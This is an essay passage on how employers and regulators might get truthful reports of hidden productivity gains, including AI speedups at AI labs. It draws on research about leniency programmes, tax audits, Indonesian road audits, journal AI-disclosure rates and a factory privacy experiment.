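Companies sometimes confess too, if confessing would hurt them less than being caught. Companies in a cartel secretly agree to keep prices high. US authorities promise lenient treatment to those that confess early, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. The programme has attracted many applications since 1993.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, modelled how cartels behave and compared its predictions with 20 years of US cases. The results were consistent with leniency both exposing more cartels and discouraging new ones. In Europe, however, data from 1990 to 2003 did not show that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder.

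Researchers see only the cartels that authorities discover, so the effect of leniency is hard to measure. Suppose a country has 100 cartels, and each year the authorities catch ten and ten new ones form. If a leniency programme doubles each cartel's chance of discovery, the authorities will catch 20 in the first year. If new cartels keep forming at the old rate, the total will gradually fall to 50, and discoveries will return to ten a year. Someone who counted only discoveries would conclude that nothing had changed, although half the cartels had gone. If leniency also discouraged companies from forming cartels, discoveries would eventually fall below ten, which could look like weaker enforcement.

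The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that companies that reported their own violations went on to comply better with the rules, and that regulators then paid less attention to them. They also found that these companies' environmental performance improved, which makes it more likely that the better compliance was real and not just a result of fewer inspections catching fewer violations.

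For AI labs, leniency would be useful only where a company had broken a rule and could expect a serious penalty. A lab that keeps quiet about its speedup has usually broken none. Even a lab that had made a false statement about its safety framework might not be tempted. Let *F* be the fine, *q* the chance of being caught and *C* the harm from bad publicity, which the company suffers whether it confesses or is caught. With a full pardon, confessing is cheaper than hiding only if

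*C* < *q* × *F* ÷ (1 − *q*).

With California's maximum fine of $1 million and a 5% chance of being caught, a company gains by confessing only if the bad publicity would cost it less than about $53,000, which is almost nothing for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Leniency would make a difference only if fines were much larger or detection much more likely.

If a team is hiding time savings together, managers could use the same idea and reward the first member who tells. This might well work, since any one person can reveal the secret. But it would also give colleagues a reason to distrust each other, which could easily harm research more than the hidden savings do. An amnesty for everyone seems more sensible, particularly in companies where staff have been using banned AI tools and cannot describe their methods without admitting it.

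### Promises about targets and jobs

No published trial appears to have tested whether workers reveal more about their use of AI when their employer promises not to raise targets or cut staff. The nearest evidence is indirect. In Sialkot, stable piece rates coincided with a warm welcome for a faster tool, and Kim and colleagues found that people cut AI users' pay less when a contract ruled out such cuts. Khandelwal, one of the researchers behind the soccer-ball experiment, argues in Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics* that employers who want truthful answers from workers about new technology may need to share its benefits with them.

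A promise is worth only as much as workers' trust in it. Take again the worker whose script saves 20 hours a week, and who would lose free time worth $25,000 over 50 weeks by telling. A promise that they can keep half of the saved hours reduces the cost to $12,500. But if the worker thinks there is a 40% chance that the employer will break the promise, the expected cost is

0.6 × $12,500 + 0.4 × $25,000 = $17,500.

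The employer would have to offer a bonus of at least that much, but the ten hours a week it gains from this worker are worth only $12,500, so the bonus makes sense only if other staff can use the script too.

A promise is easier to trust if it is short and specific. An employer that says "We will not punish you for using AI" can still raise targets next month. A written commitment to leave a team's deadlines and headcount alone for a year after the team reports a saving is much easier to check. Few companies could honestly promise never to lay anyone off, because they may have to for reasons unrelated to AI, and workers would struggle to tell those layoffs from ones caused by AI. A lab that is still hiring could easily promise to move people to other projects.

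A large lab could test such a promise by giving it in writing to 30 of 60 similar teams, chosen at random, and then asking all 60 how much time AI saves them. If the teams with the promise reported savings of 40% and the others 25%, the difference would be a first estimate of how much people had been hiding. That estimate would be too high if the promise made people feel safe to exaggerate, so the lab should also ask a random sample from both groups to demonstrate the tasks they described.

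The promise might also change how people work, because researchers who can keep some of the time they save have more reason to look for new ways to save it. By the end of the year, they might actually be faster than their colleagues. The lab would benefit, but it would have to ask within the first few weeks to find out how much its staff had already been hiding.

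## Independent records, audits and surveillance

Payments and promises give people less reason to hide the time they save. Employers and regulators can also make false reports easier to detect by collecting the same information from someone else. For example, wages are harder to underreport than cash income because employers also report wages to the tax authority, while often only the taxpayer reports cash from customers.

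### Wages and cash in Denmark

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) analysed an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

The audits showed that people hid almost none of the income that a third party, such as an employer, had also reported, but a substantial part of the income that only they reported. Third parties report most income in Denmark, so evasion was modest overall. The threatening letters and the earlier audits affected how much self-reported income people declared, but had no effect on income that a third party reported.

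A simple calculation explains the difference. Suppose hiding some income saves $400 in tax, and a taxpayer who gets caught has to pay the $400 plus a fine of another $400. If *q* is the chance of getting caught, hiding the income gains the taxpayer an average of

(1 − *q*) × $400 − *q* × $400 = $400 × (1 − 2*q*),

which is positive whenever *q* is below one half. For cash, *q* may be only a few per cent, and a letter can raise it a lot. For wages, the authority just has to compare two numbers, so *q* is close to 1 with or without a letter.

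People who want to evade tax may choose cash work, so part of the gap between the two kinds of income could come from who earns them. The evidence from the letters is stronger because they were sent at random. The matching record must also come from someone with no reason to help with the evasion. Employers normally want to report wages in full because wages are deductible from their own taxes, but an employer might be more willing to misreport the wages of a relative.

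### Village roads in Indonesia

Where no matching record exists, an auditor can try to create one. Olken (2007) did this in *Monitoring Corruption*, a study of 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme, more than its usual annual budget, and normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. After the villages had received their grants but before building started, Olken told a random group that auditors would definitely come and would read out their findings at an open village meeting.

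To find out how much money went missing, Olken's engineers dug samples out of the finished roads and estimated how much material the roads contained. The team also asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages, then compared each road's estimated cost with the village's reported spending. Some material always gets lost during construction, so the researchers measured normal losses by building test roads where they knew nothing had been stolen.

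In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, although one version of the analysis gave only 4.8, which could be due to chance. The effect was much the same in villages that auditors visited only after the road was finished, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors ordered.

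Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared even though everybody knew the auditors were coming. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork. In 38% of villages, for example, officials had not followed the rules for choosing suppliers, which is suspicious but doesn't prove theft. The audits had the most effect where the village head would face an election within two years and so had more to lose from a bad report. Missing spending in those villages fell to an estimated 6%.

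Some officials may also have found another way to benefit, by giving jobs to relatives. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who had worked on it. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials were eight points more likely. Only 30% of the households surveyed had any such work, so these are large increases. Olken thinks favouritism is the more likely explanation, partly because officials' relatives tended to get the better-paid jobs, but calls the evidence suggestive. Officials who expected an audit might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

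Olken also tried having villagers do the checking. Hundreds of invitations per village raised attendance at meetings about the project by around 40%, and some villages received anonymous comment forms as well. Neither measurably reduced the total amount missing. The invitations did reduce theft from wages, probably because workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, but hardly anyone had the same personal interest in the amount of gravel.

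Later work suggests that the two kinds of checking can interfere with each other. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a paper also called *Monitoring Corruption*, built on Olken's experiment and found that villagers' involvement reduced missing spending only where no audit was planned. Villagers may not bother to watch officials if they think an auditor is already doing it.

### Journals that require disclosure but rarely check

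Academic journals' rules on disclosing AI use have no matching record and little checking behind them, and authors rarely disclose it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had a policy on authors' use of AI. Nearly all of these policies allowed AI but required authors to disclose it. Yet only 76 of 75,172 papers published since 2023 (about 0.1%) disclosed that AI had helped with the writing.

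The share of papers disclosing AI use was rising, and reached 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. He and Bu estimate that signs of AI use were by then about 40 times as common as disclosures, which implies a rate of around 17%. The ratio is rough because it compares an estimate of how much text AI had shaped with a count of papers with disclosures, and some of that text may only have had its grammar corrected. He and Bu also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments, so they may have missed statements elsewhere.

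The policies do not seem to have made much difference. About two-thirds of the papers with a disclosure appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that had one. He and Bu also found no significant difference in how fast AI use grew in journals with and without a policy. However, some policies were very new, and papers can take many months to reach print.

Newer disclosure rates are higher but still low. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) found that 3.7% of engineering articles disclosed AI writing help in 2025, compared with none before chatbots. Words that AI models overuse, such as "delve" and "showcase", appeared in abstracts 82% more often than earlier trends predicted. Four similarly formal words that the models are not known for overusing became less common, so a general shift toward formal writing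 does not explain the increase.

Other fields have similar gaps between detected and disclosed AI use. The American Association for Cancer Research requires authors to disclose AI use in submissions to its journals. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale used a detector to find likely AI text in 23% of the abstracts submitted in 2024. Price (2025), in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*, quotes a Nature report that less than 25% of authors disclosed their use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) covers JAMA Network Open, which also has a disclosure policy. By March 2025 a detector flagged 11.2% of the journal's publications, but only a small number acknowledged using AI.

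| Publications | Signs of AI use | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Leading journals in all fields, early 2025 (He and Bu) | Around 17% | 0.43% of papers |
| AACR cancer journals, 2024 (Evanko and Di Natale; Price) | 23% of abstracts | Less than 25% of authors |
| JAMA Network Open, March 2025 (*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*) | 11.2% of publications | "Only a small number" |
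| Engineering journals, 2025 (Cokyasar) | Typical AI words 82% above trend in abstracts, 2023–2025 | 3.7% of articles |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference (*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*) | Not measured | 64% |

A detector is a poor substitute for a record like the employer's in the tax example. One detector flagged only 40% of the medical papers whose authors acknowledged using a language model. In economics, *AI and the research assistant* found that only about one in seven papers that disclosed AI use had been flagged for AI-like prose, and only about one in eight flagged papers disclosed any AI use. This is partly because an economist who uses AI to clean data leaves no trace of it in the introduction. An editor who relied on a detector to accuse authors would miss most AI use and could not prove that the flagged authors had used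 it.

The AACR's outright ban on reviewers using AI, which came without much checking, had only a brief effect. The number of reviews its detector flagged fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023, then started rising again. The paper's abstract describes the fall as more than 50%, but the drop from 46 to 34 is 26%.

### Forms that everyone fills in the same way

Giving authors an obvious place to disclose AI use helps. Elsevier, a publisher that asks for a separate declaration, accounts for most of the disclosures in Cokyasar's sample. Its disclosure rate was 7.0%, while no other named publisher exceeded 2.2%. ICLR encouraged authors to add a separate section on AI, and 64% of submissions had a disclosure. At EMNLP, a language technology conference where authors could disclose in either the paper or a submission checklist, 40% of accepted papers had a disclosure. Computer scientists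 may also be more relaxed about AI than engineers, so the higher rates at these conferences may not be due only to the form.

People may not complete a disclosure form even when it is required. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) cites a UK business school where 74% of students did not complete the compulsory declaration about AI on their coursework.

The ICLR disclosures were also less informative than the 64% suggests. Ninety-five submissions with no authors in common included an identical statement that AI had polished the language and played no part in the ideas or experiments. An AI detector classified the statement itself as AI-written. It may have been true of some of the papers, but it is useless as evidence about any of them.

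Authors mostly disclosed the least controversial uses. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and only 16.1% mentioned writing or editing code. About one submission in ten therefore acknowledged AI help with code, whereas nearly all the Microsoft engineers in the code review experiment used AI to write code. University researchers may use it less, but probably not ten times less. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a small sample of disclosures: about 80% of authors admitted to proofreading and editing, and only around 3.5% to generating text.

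An AI lab that only told researchers to declare how AI had helped with each project could expect the same kind of answer. A researcher could write "I used an agent to tidy up the code", which would satisfy the rule but leave out the three days the agent saved.

### A curtain around the production line

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) shows how closer observation can go wrong. Bernstein studied a 14,000-worker phone factory in southern China, where managers could see across floors as long as football fields. Three students born in China took jobs on the production lines, and their colleagues did not know they were researchers.

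Other workers soon taught the students faster ways to do their jobs, but the suggestion boxes were empty. One shortcut was to scan a whole roll of bar-code stickers before attaching them, which a student estimated made applying them at least four times as fast. The workers also taught the students to switch to the slower official method whenever a manager came near, so lines produced less under supervision. At the end of one line, a worker wrote down the target of 240 for the hour without looking at the computer that held the real count.

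These workers mostly wanted to avoid trouble and long explanations. They earned a flat rate per shift, so they had no piece rate to protect. A former line leader said that workers knew what worked but lacked the data managers would demand as proof. Some workers also complained about rising targets.

Bernstein originally planned to make the lines more visible. Then a worker who saw a curtain going up between two lines said they could be much more productive if it went all the way round. So Bernstein enclosed two randomly chosen lines for five months. Each line had a day and a night shift, so the experiment covered four groups of workers, with 28 other groups for comparison.

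| Average output per hour, without defects | Before the curtain | After the curtain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines with a curtain | 216.0 | 240.0 |
| Other lines | 219.1 | 218.2 |

Output behind the curtain rose by 11%, while output on the other lines hardly changed. Bernstein's more detailed estimates of the gain range from 14.5 to 25 units an hour. Only two physical lines had curtains, so something peculiar to them could have affected the size of the result. Workers probably did not just try harder because they felt special, since the night shift thought the curtain was there for something the day shift was doing, and its output rose too.

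Workers gave three reasons for the improvement and thought all three mattered about equally. They could fix small problems without waiting for permission, try new ideas before having to defend them, and work without interruptions or play-acting. They also started learning each other's jobs.

The workers still told managers no more than before. They moved the whiteboard outside the curtain and kept writing up smooth hourly figures that met the target. Inside, they put the true count on screens where the whole team could see it. The curtain made hiding easier, and the workers spent the time they saved on production.

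Managers found out anyway, because the factory's computers counted every finished unit. Analysts noticed the higher output in their reports after about a month, and many people then went behind the curtain to see what had changed. The factory could safely let workers keep their methods private because it had an independent record of their results. An AI lab has no equally good count of useful research, so if it gave researchers the same privacy, it might never notice what they had found.

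The factory workers also couldn't leave if they finished early and had to stand at their stations until the shift ended. A researcher who saves three days can use them however they like, so more privacy might lead to more experiments or to more free time.

### What these tests leave open for AI labs

No published study appears to have tested whether any of these methods reveals hidden time savings in an AI lab. The table separates the proposals from the evidence for them.

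| Proposal | Closest evidence | Still untested |
|---|---|---|
| Compare reports with agent logs and cloud bills | Danish taxpayers hid almost no income that a third party also reported | Whether a record of AI use makes people honest about the time it saves |
| Review a random sample of work sessions | The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending on Indonesian roads | Whether reviewers can recognise time that a researcher has kept |
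| Give outside reviewers the raw data | Engineers who dug up roads found losses that the accounts did not show | How far this would change a lab's published speedup |
| Keep measurement apart from appraisal | Workers produced more when managers couldn't watch their methods | Whether researchers would also disclose more |

### Agent logs and cloud bills as matching records

An agent log could discourage researchers from misreporting AI use, much as an employer's report discourages taxpayers from misreporting wages. A researcher who knows that the company has the log has little to gain from denying that an agent ran the experiment. But the log can't confirm how much time AI saved, because it covers only the two days the experiment took. Only the researcher reports the five days it would have taken without AI, just as only the taxpayer reports cash income. If researchers respond as the Danish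 taxpayers did, labs will get honest answers about AI use and much less reliable ones about time saved.

A lab could create a second record of those five days by asking another researcher, who won't do the work, to estimate beforehand how long it would take without AI. If this person estimates 40 hours and the records show that the work took 16, the speedup is 2.5. If the researcher who did the work says it would have taken only 20 hours by hand, the speedup by that estimate is 1.25, and someone should ask about the difference.

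One such estimate proves very little, because people are bad at predicting how long research takes. If individual estimates are typically off by 50%, but the errors are independent and go in both directions, the average of 100 estimates would be off by only about 5%. Averaging doesn't remove shared errors, though. If nobody at the lab remembers what it was like to write code by hand, all the estimates might be too high.

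Whether a record counts as independent depends on who is checking whom. A manager can use the lab's own logs to check a researcher, but a regulator checking the lab would want a record the lab doesn't control. Many labs rent computing power, so a cloud provider's bill could provide one. Suppose a lab reports that agents used 1 million chip-hours on internal research, and the bill shows 10 million in total. If the lab can document 5 million for customers and 3 million for training, it still has to explain the remaining 1 million.

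A cloud provider's bill would not show what the computing hours achieved, and a lab that owns its data centres may not have one. The provider might also be an unreliable source if it has invested in the lab and would lose money from bad news.

### Random reviews of work sessions

Reviewers could examine a random sample of completed tasks, using the agent's transcript, experiment start and stop times, and the final result. They would judge how long the work would have taken without AI and whether it was ready well before the researcher handed it in. METR has tried using its own staff's transcripts to estimate how long work would have taken without AI.

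The sample has to include people whose answers look unremarkable. Anthropic followed up only on the more worrying answers to its survey of 16 staff. A lab that checked only large claims of time saved would similarly miss everyone who understated their savings.

The sample doesn't need to be huge. If reviewers look at 100 tasks and find undisclosed savings in 20 of them, the estimate of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. With 400 tasks, the margin would be about four points. These margins are almost the same for a lab with 500 researchers as for one with 5,000.

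A lab could check its reviewers with a method like Olken's test roads. It could mix in some tasks that people had recently done without AI, remove any sign of this, and ask the reviewers how long the tasks should take. If they guessed 30 hours for tasks that took 20, the lab would know to reduce their other estimates by about a third. Such tasks will become harder to find as fewer people work without AI.

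### Measurement without appraisal

Audits in Indonesia worked because officials feared the consequences. It would be a mistake to use that fear on individual researchers. Suppose a lab reviews 5% of tasks at random, and a researcher hides the time saved on one task a month. The chance that reviewers pick at least one of those tasks within a year is

1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 46%.

If reviewers had only a 50% chance of recognising the hidden time, the researcher's chance of getting caught would be about 26%. That may be enough to worry people, but instead of reporting the time saved, they could let the agent sit idle between steps or switch to a personal account. Both would make the records worse, and idling the agent would also slow down research, much as the factory workers slowed down whenever a manager walked past.

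A safer design would give the logs to a small measurement team that managers can't question about individuals. The team would remove names before anyone reviewed a session, and report results only for large groups. The company would promise in writing not to use the findings in appraisals or to set individual targets. Researchers would then have less reason to change their behavior to look good, although they might still worry that managers would raise everyone's targets after seeing the totals. NASA's handling of pilots' reports suggests that an outside body might be easier to trust with the names.

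Penalties make more sense for the company than for individual researchers, because the company is responsible for what it tells regulators and the public. An outside auditor could check whether a published speedup follows from the company's own data, and the company could face a serious fine for a false statement. Researchers would have nothing to fear from this kind of audit, because it would cover the company's calculations and honesty, not how researchers work.

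### Outside reviewers and what they would miss

Olken learned more by digging up roads than the official auditors could prove from receipts. Reviewers at an AI lab would similarly need the original logs and compute records, not just a summary. They should also choose which projects to examine, late enough that nobody can tidy them up first. METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on the company's consent, but an auditor with legal powers could demand the data and still keep trade secrets out of the published report.

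Even a good audit can push the problem elsewhere, as may have happened when Indonesian officials hired their relatives. If auditors counted agent hours only in the research department, a lab could run some agents from an engineering account. If they looked only at merged code, more work could move into unmerged scripts. Reviewers could make this harder by choosing some of their measures at random each year and comparing them with totals that are hard to shift, such as the lab's total computing bill.

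Regulators should also keep other reporting channels open. If lab employees assume auditors will find any problem, they may stop raising concerns themselves, as villagers seem to have done in Indonesia. Auditors who visit once a year would then lose the help of the people most likely to know where to look.
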